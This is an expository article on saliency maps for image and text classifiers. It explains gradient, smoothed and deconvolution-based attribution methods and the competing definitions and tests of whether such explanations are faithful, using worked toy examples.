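# Saliency maps and the faithfulness of explanations for individual model decisions

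## What a saliency map is and what faithfulness means

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each part of an input, meant to show how much each part mattered to one decision by a trained model. For a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores form a second picture of the same size, bright where a pixel supposedly mattered. For a text, the parts are words or fragments of words. Each score is called an attribution, and an attribution method is a rule for computing the scores from a model and an input. People use saliency maps to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, to find out why a model made a mistake, or to explain a rejection to a loan applicant.

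The term "saliency map" is also used in the study of vision, where it means a map of the regions of a scene where people's eyes land first, as measured with eye-tracking equipment. The maps discussed here describe a model, which need not depend on the things that catch a person's eye.

An explanation of one decision also differs from a summary of a whole model. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes how to produce both from the same image classifier, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For the summary, the researchers started with a blank image and adjusted its pixels until the classifier's score for a chosen class was high, with a penalty on large pixel values. This produced an artificial picture of what the classifier responds to in that class, without using any particular photograph. For the explanation, they took one photograph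 and one class, and scored the photograph's pixels. The two results can differ because a model can rely on grass for most cow pictures but on horns for the one being explained.

### What an image classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image and three per pixel for a colour image. It passes the list through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another.

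A convolution slides a small grid of weights, say three by three, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each of the nine pixel values by the corresponding weight and adds up the products, usually with a constant called a bias. If the weights are positive on the left of the grid and negative on the right, the sum is large wherever a bright region is just left of a dark one. A layer holds many such grids, and training sets their weights.

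A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A deep network needs some nonlinear step like this because a chain of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write a network as linear maps alternating with nonlinear functions. They note that this covers convolutions, which amount to matrix multiplications once the pixels are suitably rearranged.

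Max pooling shrinks the list by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. For example, it keeps the 4 from the values 1, 4, 0 and 2.

The last layer gives one number per class, the logit, which is the class's score before any conversion into a probability. The softmax function makes the conversion. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / [exp(S(1)) + exp(S(2)) + ...]

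where S(c) is the logit of class c. The choice between explaining the logit and explaining the probability has consequences. Take two classes with logits 2 and 0, which give the first class a probability of about 0.88. If the second logit drops to −2, that probability rises to about 0.98, although the first logit has not moved. For this reason Simonyan and colleagues worked with the logits when they drew their class pictures: a procedure that pushes up a probability can succeed merely by pushing down the rival classes.

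We also need the derivative of the output with respect to an input, which is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the derivative of the "cat" logit with respect to some pixel is 3, then raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per pixel. Backpropagation computes it in a single pass from the output back to the input, multiplying the derivatives of successive layers. A ReLU contributes a factor of 1 if its input was positive and 0 if it was negative. Max pooling passes the derivative back only to the value it kept. Training uses the same procedure to compute derivatives with respect to the weights, but for an explanation the weights stay fixed and the derivatives are taken with respect to the pixels. The simplest saliency maps consist only of these pixel derivatives.

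### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. The now standard wording of this distinction comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on models that process text. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction.

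A saliency map can look right without being faithful. Wang and colleagues cite an example from Marco Ribeiro and his co-authors, in which an image model told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. Suppose that an attribution method, applied to one of this model's decisions, marks the animal's muzzle and ears. The map looks right because a person would look there, but it is unfaithful because the model relied on the snow. A map that marked the snow would be faithful, though most viewers would take it for a malfunction.

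Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a stranger case, in which a system for text highlights random nouns and verbs whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because they learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation. But the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, so better decisions by users cannot establish that an explanation is faithful.

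They therefore advise against judging a map's faithfulness by inspection or by comparison with human annotations of the "right" evidence. Inspection would require already knowing how the model decides, and anyone who knew that would not need the map. Annotations record what the model should have used, but a useful explanation has to cover wrong decisions as well as right ones. The same objection applies to a common test for image maps, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. That test rewards a map for marking the husky even if the model relied on something else.

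*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also found that neither plausible explanations nor robust models were a reliable sign of faithfulness. It compared several ways of training models with guidance about which evidence to use, in a controlled setting where the data contained a shortcut. One method made the models more robust when the shortcut changed but lowered the score for how well the explanations captured the model's current decision process. Others improved plausibility more consistently than they improved that score.

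How much this matters depends on the use. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. In lending, the law requires explanations to be faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses the notices that creditors in the United States must send when they refuse credit. Each notice must give the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the regulation requires these to describe accurately the factors that the creditor actually considered. Part of the purpose is to discourage discrimination, and a notice cannot do that if a lender can substitute a harmless reason for the real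 one.

### Making faithfulness testable

A saliency map can't be compared directly with "the reasoning process behind the prediction". A network's computation is fully open to inspection, but it consists of millions of multiplications, and a map compresses them into one number per pixel. Wang and colleagues treat the scores as unknowns in an equation, one for each input part, with the prediction as the only known quantity, so infinitely many sets of scores fit it. Researchers have therefore replaced the general idea of faithfulness with narrower properties that they can check. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of attribution methods and ways to evaluate them, stress that these properties are not equivalent. Most of the debate is about four of them.

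- Dependence on the learned parameters. If someone replaces the trained weights with random numbers, the map should change, since it can hardly describe what a model has learned if it looks the same when the learning is gone. Sarpong and Commey class such randomization tests as necessary and not sufficient.
- Agreement with removal. If the map ranks some pixels highest, deleting them should lower the output more than deleting others would. The weakness is that an image with holes in it may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall for that reason alone.
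- Adding up to the output. The attributions should sum to the output minus the output at a baseline, a neutral input such as an all-black image. This property is called completeness, and a method built to have it passes the check automatically.
- Recovery of a known cause. An experimenter plants a feature that predicts the label in the training data, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and looks at whether the map marks it. Here there is a right answer, though only for the kind of cause that the experimenter thought to plant.

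A map can have one of these properties and be worthless when judged by another. For example, a map could divide the difference between the model's output for the image and its output at the baseline equally among all the pixels. This map would satisfy completeness exactly for every model and every image, but it would give no information about which pixels mattered.

Even saliency maps based on the same idea can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues showed this by comparing three maps on a constructed model with four inputs, each either on or off. The model's score is 20 when all the inputs are on, and switching them off one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

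| Attributions | Mean squared error in predicting the four single-input drops | Score with only the top two inputs kept | Drop in score when the top two inputs are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 6 | 19 |

The first map is best if faithfulness means predicting what each single change does. The second is best if it means marking inputs that are enough to support the score, and the third is best if it means marking inputs that the score depends on. All three measurements are correct. The example is artificial, but Sarpong and Commey cite work by Richard Tomsett and colleagues that found something similar among metrics in actual use. The method that ranked highest on one metric often ranked lowest on another.

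Researchers draw different conclusions from such results. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that the field was asking for too much. They reasoned that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so people will eventually find inputs on which any method misleads, and these counterexamples are weak evidence about whether the method is good enough to use. They wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of inputs. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the problem starts earlier, because the scores alone don't determine what a map means. One reader may take a high score to mean that the output would fall without that part of the input, and another that this part would be enough by itself. On their account, faithfulness is a shared but incomplete requirement, and the purpose of the explanation has to supply the rest.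 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations of text models, still calls assessing faithfulness an open problem because the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

The second diagnosis seems more useful for comparing methods, because grading faithfulness by degree helps only after someone has settled what the scale measures. A claim that a map is faithful is incomplete unless it specifies the sense of faithfulness.

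### A network small enough to check by hand

One assumption behind the testing of heat maps, which Jacovi and Goldberg identified but did not endorse, is that different parts of an input contribute independently of each other. This assumption fails easily. Shanklin and colleagues give a lending example in which a model adds a penalty if either of two factors in an application is adverse. When both are adverse, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. If a factor's score is the effect of changing that factor alone, the scores attribute none of the penalty to either factor, even though the two caused it.

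A network with two inputs and one ReLU has the same structure, and it will serve as the test case for the methods in later sections. It comes from a diagram in Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper that introduced the DeepLIFT method:

h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)

y = 1 − h

The inputs x1 and x2 can stand for the amounts of two kinds of evidence for a class, and y for the resulting score. When the total evidence is between 0 and 1, y equals the total. Above 1, the ReLU gives zero and y stays at 1. In this state, called saturation, the inputs have already had their full effect, and small changes to them no longer change the output.

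| Point | x1 | x2 | h | y | y if x1 alone is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This model's behaviour is fully known and fits in two lines, so any dispute over the right attribution for x1 must be about what the attribution should mean.

At A the output is 0.6, and removing x1 lowers it by 0.3, so 0.3 seems a natural score for x1. The two scores of 0.3 then add up to the output. But the output also rises by one unit for each unit of x1, so a score of 1 would measure how strongly y responds to x1 at that point.

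At B the candidate scores differ more. Setting x1 to zero doesn't change the output, because x2 is enough on its own, which suggests a score of 0. The same argument gives x2 a score of 0, although y is 1 and would be 0 if both inputs were absent. Sharing the output equally gives each input 0.5, but changing x1 alone can't lower the output by 0.5 unless x1 goes below zero. Finally, x1 alone would also have brought y to 1, which supports a score of 1. Which of these scores would a faithful map assign to x1?

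## The gradient as a measure of sensitivity

If the score for x1 is defined as the rate at which the output responds to a small change in x1, then in the small network it is 1 at A and 0 at B, where the output is saturated. A gradient map is a collection of such rates, and it requires no baseline or rule for dividing credit among the inputs.

### Derivatives as explanations

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed this kind of explanation for classifiers in general. Take a classifier that gives the probability p(x) of a positive label for an input x with d features. The explanation of its decision on that input is the gradient of the probability there:

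e(x) = (∂p/∂x1, ∂p/∂x2, ..., ∂p/∂xd)

The sign of an entry shows whether a slight increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how fast.

Their main study came from drug discovery. A compound is mutagenic if it can cause mutations in DNA, and drug developers want to avoid such compounds. Baehrens and colleagues took 6,512 compounds with known laboratory results and described each by 142 counts of particular substructures in the molecule. On 2,000 of the compounds they trained a Gaussian process classifier, a model that computes smoothly varying probabilities from an input's similarity to the training examples. They then calculated gradients for the other 4,512.

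Chemists already knew that some substructures tend to make molecules mutagenic (toxicophores) and that others counteract them (detoxicophores), but the researchers did not give the classifier this information. Nine of the ten known toxicophores had positive gradients. In a ranking of all 142 features by average gradient, those nine had a mean rank of 19, while the five detoxicophores had a mean rank of 138.

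A summary of the whole model could have produced a ranking like this, but only a local explanation gives the right answer for steroids, a family of molecules built on four fused carbon rings. Epoxides, small rings containing an oxygen atom, are toxicophores. Almost all the non-steroids with an epoxide had positive gradients for it, while almost all the steroids with one had gradients just below zero. Toxicologists had described this immunity of steroids in 1983, and the classifier had learned it from the data. The gradients also suggested that steroids are less affected by a second toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, a pattern the researchers had not seen discussed in the pharmaceutical literature.

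Baehrens and colleagues point out that the gradient follows the classifier by definition, because it is the derivative of the classifier's own output. Its agreement with toxicology therefore shows mainly that the classifier learned some real chemistry. The tenth toxicophore, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked only 81st, which the researchers attribute to too few training compounds containing it. Its low score correctly reflects this classifier's low sensitivity to aromatic nitrosamine, even though the group is a known cause of toxicity.

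Far from the training data, this type of classifier returns a probability of 0.5. If the nearest predictions are negative, moving further out raises the probability toward 0.5, so the gradient points away from all the data, including the positive examples. This is an accurate description of the classifier, even though it looks like a mistake.

A derivative is less reliable as a basis for advice. The features here are counts, and a chemist can add one epoxide to a molecule but not a hundredth of one. The derivative predicts the effect of adding a whole epoxide only if the probability keeps changing at about the same rate as the count rises by one.

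### Explaining a stand-in

Some classifiers give only a label, and a label has no useful derivative: it stays constant until it jumps. For these, Baehrens and colleagues built a stand-in. They collected inputs, recorded the label that the classifier gave to each, and estimated the probability of a label c at any point x by a weighted vote:

p(c | x) = [sum of k(x − xi) over inputs labelled c] / [sum of k(x − xi) over all inputs]

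where k is a bell-shaped function that gives nearby inputs more weight. They chose its width so that the stand-in and the classifier disagreed on as few labels as possible, and took the gradient of the stand-in.

In one trial, the classifier separated handwritten twos from eights, and the stand-in disagreed with it on 2% of the test images. For some twos, the gradients were large on blank pixels where added strokes would turn the two into an eight. A measure of sensitivity can therefore mark something absent from the image, because adding it would change the output.

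As Baehrens and colleagues point out, the stand-in gives exactly the same explanation for two classifiers that agree on all labels. They consider this reasonable, but it can make the explanation unfaithful. Suppose that every wolf in a collection of photographs has both snow behind it and a long muzzle, and every husky has neither. One classifier uses only the snow and another uses only the muzzle, so they agree on every photograph. If the two features are coded as numbers, with wolves at (1, 1) and huskies at (0, 0), the stand-in's probability depends only on the sum of the features. It therefore gives snow and muzzle equal scores for both classifiers, which is wrong in both cases because each classifier uses only one feature.

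Researchers can partly address this problem by generating new inputs and running the classifier on them. The two classifiers would label a photograph of a wolf without snow differently. If two classifiers gave the same label to every possible input, it would be less objectionable for them to share an explanation. But no sample covers all possible photographs, and Baehrens and colleagues themselves warn that fitting the stand-in needs care when there are many features.

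The width of the bell curve raises the same problem. In one of the researchers' illustrations, the width that matched the classifier most accurately gave zero gradients everywhere except near the boundary between the classes. A larger width matched the classifier less accurately but gave arrows pointing towards the boundary from further away, which the researchers thought more useful in practice. An even larger width gave arrows pointing in wrong directions.

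### A saliency map for a deep network

Simonyan and colleagues could differentiate their image classifier directly and needed no stand-in. They started from a linear model, in which the logit for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. There, the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but near a given image I0 a linear function approximates it:

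S(I) ≈ S(I0) + w · (I − I0)

where S is the logit and w is its gradient at I0. This is a first-order Taylor expansion. In the small network, the expansion at A is y ≈ x1 + x2, which is exact until the total reaches 1. At B it is y ≈ 1. That is also exact nearby, but it predicts an output of 1 at the origin, where the true output is 0.

To turn w into a picture, they took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of each pixel's three values, one each for red, green and blue. A pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets a score of 0.7. They averaged ten such maps, computed on cropped and mirrored versions of the image.

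Maps of the same derivatives can look very different depending on how they are displayed. Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest why this often helps with photographs. A classifier that detects balls may have negative derivatives for a dark ball on a bright background and positive ones for a white ball on a dark background, although the ball matters equally in both. For handwritten digits that are always white on black, the sign is informative and worth keeping. They also found that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, so a map can look almost entirely black unless the extreme values are capped.

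Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to locate objects. They treated the most salient 5% of pixels in each map as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background's. A standard program then divided the image by colour, and they drew a box around the largest connected region as their guess. They made one guess for each of the classifier's five highest-scoring classes. This method had an error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localization challenge, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained for the task. Their classifier was trained without any boxes, but the method beat their own fully supervised entry from the year before, which had an error of 50.0%.

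The result shows that large gradients tend to lie on objects, but it doesn't establish that the maps are faithful, because a map can highlight the object even when the classifier relied on the background. The result also depended partly on colour segmentation, which Simonyan and colleagues added because a map might mark only the most distinctive part of an object. A faithful map could reasonably do this, but it would score lower in a localization contest.

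So far, a gradient map looks faithful in a narrow sense, because it gives the exact effect of small input changes on the output under study. But explaining the model's decision may require considering larger changes or a different output.

### Saturation

The gradient's two zeros at B correctly describe the effect of small changes, but they don't explain why y is 1. They occur because there is more than enough evidence for the class, so the map is blank when that evidence is strongest. A lender that used gradients to find the principal reasons for a refusal might find none if the applicant failed by a wide margin. Shrikumar and colleagues treat this as a failure of gradients and designed DeepLIFT partly to avoid it, by measuring the difference from a baseline instead of the local rate of change.

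Baehrens and colleagues had encountered a related problem. They considered three clusters of data points side by side, with the middle cluster belonging to a different class from the other two. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of its class is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero in every direction, including the horizontal, even though only horizontal position matters.

Their remedy uses the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes. Suppose the probability of leaving the middle class is 1 − exp(−x1²), where x1 is the horizontal position. At x1 = 0, its first derivative is 0 and its second derivative is 2, while all derivatives involving the vertical position x2 are 0. The second derivative is therefore largest in the horizontal direction. This identifies x1 as the relevant feature, but the Hessian cannot give a sign, because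 moving left or right has the same effect.

Second derivatives can help at a local maximum, but not where the output is flat. In the small network, they are all zero at B because the output is constant in the whole region around it. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge that their approach gives no meaningful explanation where the probability is flat. They suggest using a stand-in model with a wider bell curve, but the non-zero scores would then describe the stand-in rather than the original model.

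Whether the blank map is faithful depends on what it is used to explain. It correctly predicts the effect of every sufficiently small change at B. But identifying which evidence produced the score requires information about inputs further away, which the gradient at B does not provide.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) used this fact to object to gradient maps of logits. Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities and decisions unchanged for every input. But it changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

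A model with two classes and two inputs makes this concrete. Let the first logit be 2·x1 and the second be 0, so that x2 plays no part. Now add 5·x2 to both. At the point (1, 1):

| Model | Logits | Probability of class 1 | Gradient of the first logit | Gradient of the difference between the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 0 | 0.88 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Altered | 7 and 5 | 0.88 | (2, 5) | (2, 0) |

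In the altered model, a map of the first logit gives x2 the highest score, although x2 does not affect the probability of either class at any input. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit and its gradient mean nothing on their own.

Training doesn't prevent such functions from arising in real networks, even if nobody adds them deliberately. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) observes that, because the softmax cancels any shift common to all the logits, training does not push these shifts to relate systematically to image features. In an ordinary network, the common part of the logits is therefore an incidental result of training. It may distort the saliency maps people actually use, but this argument does not prove that it does.

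A better reply is to explain something else. The gradient of the difference between two logits is the same for both models in the table, and so is the gradient of the probability. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) confirmed this on an altered image network: maps made from the logits were badly distorted, and maps made from the probabilities did not change. With more than two classes, the gradient of the logarithm of a probability shows how the cancellation works:

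∇ log P(c) = ∇S(c) − [P(1)·∇S(1) + P(2)·∇S(2) + ...]

The bracketed term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities. The gradient of any term common to all the logits appears once in ∇S(c) and once in the average, so it cancels. In the table's example, the result is about (0.24, 0) for both models.

The reply succeeds, but it changes the question. Simonyan and colleagues used logits to keep rival classes out of their class pictures, and a map of the probability brings those classes back. It shows what favours "cat" over the alternatives, so a pixel can score highly because it counts against "dog". A map of a logit difference requires someone to choose the rival, and what favours "cat" over "dog" may differ from what favours "cat" over "truck".

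Probabilities also saturate. With two classes, the gradient of a class's probability P equals P·(1 − P) times the gradient of the logit difference, and at P = 0.999 that factor is about 0.001. The factor is the same for every pixel, so in exact arithmetic it doesn't change how the pixels rank. However, Srinivas and Fleuret warn that when a prediction is confident, the gradient of the training loss (minus the logarithm of the probability) is so small that noise left over from training can dominate it.

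They also give an argument that applies beyond logits. If a ripple of height 0.001 is added to the loss and completes thousands of cycles over a short distance, the loss hardly changes, but its derivatives can change by 10 or more. As an objection to faithfulness, this argument is weaker than the one about shifts. The shift leaves all the probabilities exactly the same, so a map of the decision should not change. The ripple does alter the model's response to tiny changes in the input, and the gradient measures that response. It is unclear, though, whether anyone wants to know about the effects of changes so small.

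Training does not constrain logit gradients, yet they often resemble the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits contain an unintended model of what images in each class look like. One can read exp(S(c)), up to a constant, as the model's estimate of how common an image is within class c, so the logit's gradient points towards more typical images of the class. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that pulled this implied estimate closer to the real data or pushed it away. They judged each map by deleting the pixels it ranked lowest and measuring how much accuracy remained. A closer match to the data gave better maps, and the version pushed away from the data gave the worst. However, the closer match also lowered the network's accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

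Srinivas and Fleuret also used the gradients of all the versions to explain the decisions of the ordinary network alone. The gradients of the better-matched versions scored better at finding unimportant pixels than the ordinary network's own. Their success cannot come from containing the ordinary network's derivatives, which makes it hard to take such scores as a sign of faithfulness.

### Noisy maps and smoothing

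Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with high scores scattered over pixels that seem meaningless to a viewer. Smilkov and colleagues favoured the explanation that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image, though they admitted that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. In one example, they moved from an image to a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell apart from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

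Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · [G(x + ε1) + G(x + ε2) + ... + G(x + εn)]

where G is the gradient and each ε is a fresh draw of random noise with standard deviation σ. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well for photographs, and that more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Their evidence was visual. Having no ground truth, they inspected 200 images and judged whether the highlights stayed on the object and whether maps for two classes in one image differed. By the standard of Jacovi and Goldberg, that is evidence of plausibility.

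*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) writes SmoothGrad as the expected gradient over the noise, which is easy to calculate for the small network because it has only two inputs. At B, adding noise with standard deviation 0.5 to each input gives the total x1 + x2 a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.71. The gradient is (1, 1) if the total falls below 1, which happens about 8% of the time, and (0, 0) otherwise. Smoothing therefore raises each input's score from 0 to about 0.08, recovering a little of the evidence that saturation hid. At A, the same noise lowers each score from 1 to about 0.71, because some of the noisy copies are saturated.

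The values 0.08 and 0.71 are derivatives of a blurred network, not of the original network. The blurred network's output at each point is the original network's average output over noisy copies of that point. One can call SmoothGrad faithful to the blurred network, but the original network made the decision. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that methods that smooth explanations produce surrogate models, which makes the explanations less faithful. They call the resulting discrepancy an "explanation gap" and propose a way to measure it.

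Baehrens and colleagues had also suggested averaging gradients over a small box around the input to reduce the influence of outliers in the training data. They noted that the model itself is wrong near an outlier. Averaging there makes the explanation more accurate about the world but less faithful to the model.

Some smoothing of the gradient can nevertheless improve a map's predictions about changes of realistic size. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measured how much a map changes when the input moves slightly, and its infidelity, which is high when the map poorly predicts how the output changes under perturbations of the input. On handwritten digits, as the smoothing radius grew from 0.1 to 2.0, the maps became steadily more stable, but infidelity first fell and then rose, so the most stable map was not the most faithful by this measure. A plausible reason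 is that an unsmoothed gradient describes changes too small to matter for this measure, while a heavily smoothed one describes inputs too far away.

### Similar images with different maps

A network that returns the larger of two inputs, as max pooling does, outputs 0.51 at both (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51), but its gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. A change of 0.01 in each input therefore moves the whole attribution from one input to the other without affecting the output.

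Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, found the same behaviour in image classifiers. They took 512 correctly classified photographs and compared maps before and after pixel changes that a viewer would not notice and that did not alter the predicted class. After the largest random changes they compared, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000, on average. Deliberately chosen changes disrupted the maps more. The problem affected DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline, as well as plain gradients, though integrated gradients were the hardest to disrupt.

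The analysis again uses the Hessian, H. If the input changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by roughly H·δ. In a linear model H is zero, so the map never changes. When a nonlinear model has many thousands of inputs, tiny changes to many of them can together change the map substantially.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that imperceptible changes to an image can make its saliency map resemble almost any chosen picture. For instance, they could alter a photograph of a dog so that its map resembled that of a cat photograph. The class probabilities stayed nearly constant, and the result held for six explanation methods and four network designs.

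They explain this by the shape of the surface formed by all inputs that share the same output. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface, so the more sharply the surface curves, the faster the gradient changes direction along it. For networks with smooth units, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the gradient's direction between two points on the surface is at most the largest curvature times the distance between them along the surface. ReLU networks have kinks, where the curvature is unbounded. The max example has its kink where the two inputs are equal.

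This suggested another way of smoothing, which replaces each ReLU by a rounded version, softplus, when computing the map:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(β·z))

A large β gives almost a ReLU, and a small β a gentle bend. The curvature bound is proportional to β, so a smaller β gives more stable maps. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a value around 1 worked well, and that for a single-layer network the method is equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise. Applied to the small network, the two approaches give similar scores per input:

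| Method | Score at A | Score at B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Gradient with softplus, β = 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The scores at B now depend heavily on a setting the user chooses, and nothing in the network determines whether x1 should get 0.08 or 0.27.

Ghorbani and colleagues themselves say that instability does not show the original gradient map was unfaithful. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity at the original input and, after a perturbation, at the new one, so any difference between the two maps comes from the network. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) concludes more generally that a faithful method should reflect a model's discontinuities, and that one should demand stable scores only if the model itself is stable. In the max example, a map that gave both inputs 0.5 at both points would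 be stable, but it would misstate the sensitivity at (0.51, 0.50), where lowering x2 has no effect and raising it has none until it passes 0.51.

I find this reply convincing as a defence of the method, but accepting it limits what anyone can do with the map. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a clinician who investigates the part of a pathology image that a map marks as important for a malignant classification. If the map for an image that looks identical would mark a different region, the map is a poor guide to where to take a biopsy, however accurately it describes the network's response at one set of pixel values.

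Smoothing the network itself leaves less instability for a faithful map to reflect, whereas smoothing only the explanation leaves the network's response to small input changes as it is. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that models which resist small perturbations also tend to have more stable explanations. On handwritten digits, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* found that a network trained to resist such perturbations had more stable maps and lower infidelity than an ordinary one, for every explanation method in the comparison.

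## Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

A gradient map predicts how the output would change if the pixels changed slightly. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, instead wanted to see which part of a photograph had caused a strong response in a unit deep inside an image classifier. Their method and a later refinement, guided backpropagation, produce much cleaner pictures than the gradient, although they differ from it in only one step of the computation.

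### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

In a convolutional layer, each small grid of weights, or filter, produces one response at every position in the image. The responses of one filter form a feature map, and a single response is an activation. To trace an activation back to the image, Zeiler and Fergus ran the classifier in reverse with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. It needs no training because it reuses the classifier's own weights. The steps are:

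1. Run the photograph through the classifier. At each max-pooling step, record which position held the largest value. These records are called switches.
2. Keep the chosen activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back in the position that the switch recorded and fill the rest with zeros. If pooling had kept the 4 from the values 1, 4, 0 and 2, a backward value of 5 becomes 0, 5, 0 and 0.
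4. Rectify: turn negative values into zero. The activations of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.
5. Filter: send each unit's value back to the inputs it read from, multiplied by the weights it had applied to them. If a unit had computed 2a − b, a backward value of 3 sends 6 to a and −3 to b. For a convolution, this amounts to flipping each filter vertically and horizontally.
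6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the values reach the pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus say the resulting picture shows "what input pattern originally caused a given activation". Because the switches come from one photograph, the picture resembles a small piece of that photograph, and structures that contributed more to the activation stand out more.

Zeiler and Fergus displayed the nine strongest responses of each feature map in this way, next to the matching patches of the photographs. In one case the patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed grass in the background of each. The reconstructions also revealed artefacts in the second layer of an earlier classifier, whose first-layer filters moved across the image four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus then used smaller filters and steps of two pixels, and the new classifier was more accurate.

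### Covering parts of the image

Zeiler and Fergus also used a method, now known as occlusion, that treats the classifier as a closed box. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the classifier, and repeated this with the square at positions across the whole image. At each position they recorded the probability of the correct class, and these probabilities form a saliency map of the decision. They also recorded the total activity of one feature map in the top convolutional layer, the one that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

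They showed three examples. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the strongest feature responded to the dog's face, and covering the face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". When the face was covered but the ball was visible, the classifier's prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature responded to the text on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the third photograph, the strongest feature responded to people's faces, but the probability of the correct class depended on a dog.

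The car example shows why a picture of a strong feature does not explain the decision. Zeiler and Fergus point out that the classifier uses many feature maps, and an activation affects a class only through the weights connecting it to that class. If those weights acted directly on the logit, an activation of 10 with a weight of 0.1 would add 1 to it, while an activation of 3 with a weight of 2 would add 6. A deconvnet picture of the larger activation could accurately show what excited the unit and still miss most of the evidence for the class.

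When Zeiler and Fergus used a large square to cover the region that appeared in a deconvnet picture, the activity of the corresponding feature map also fell. They took this as validation of the pictures. It is good evidence that the pictures mark the right place, at least in these examples, but the square is too large to confirm the fine edges and textures that make the pictures look so informative.

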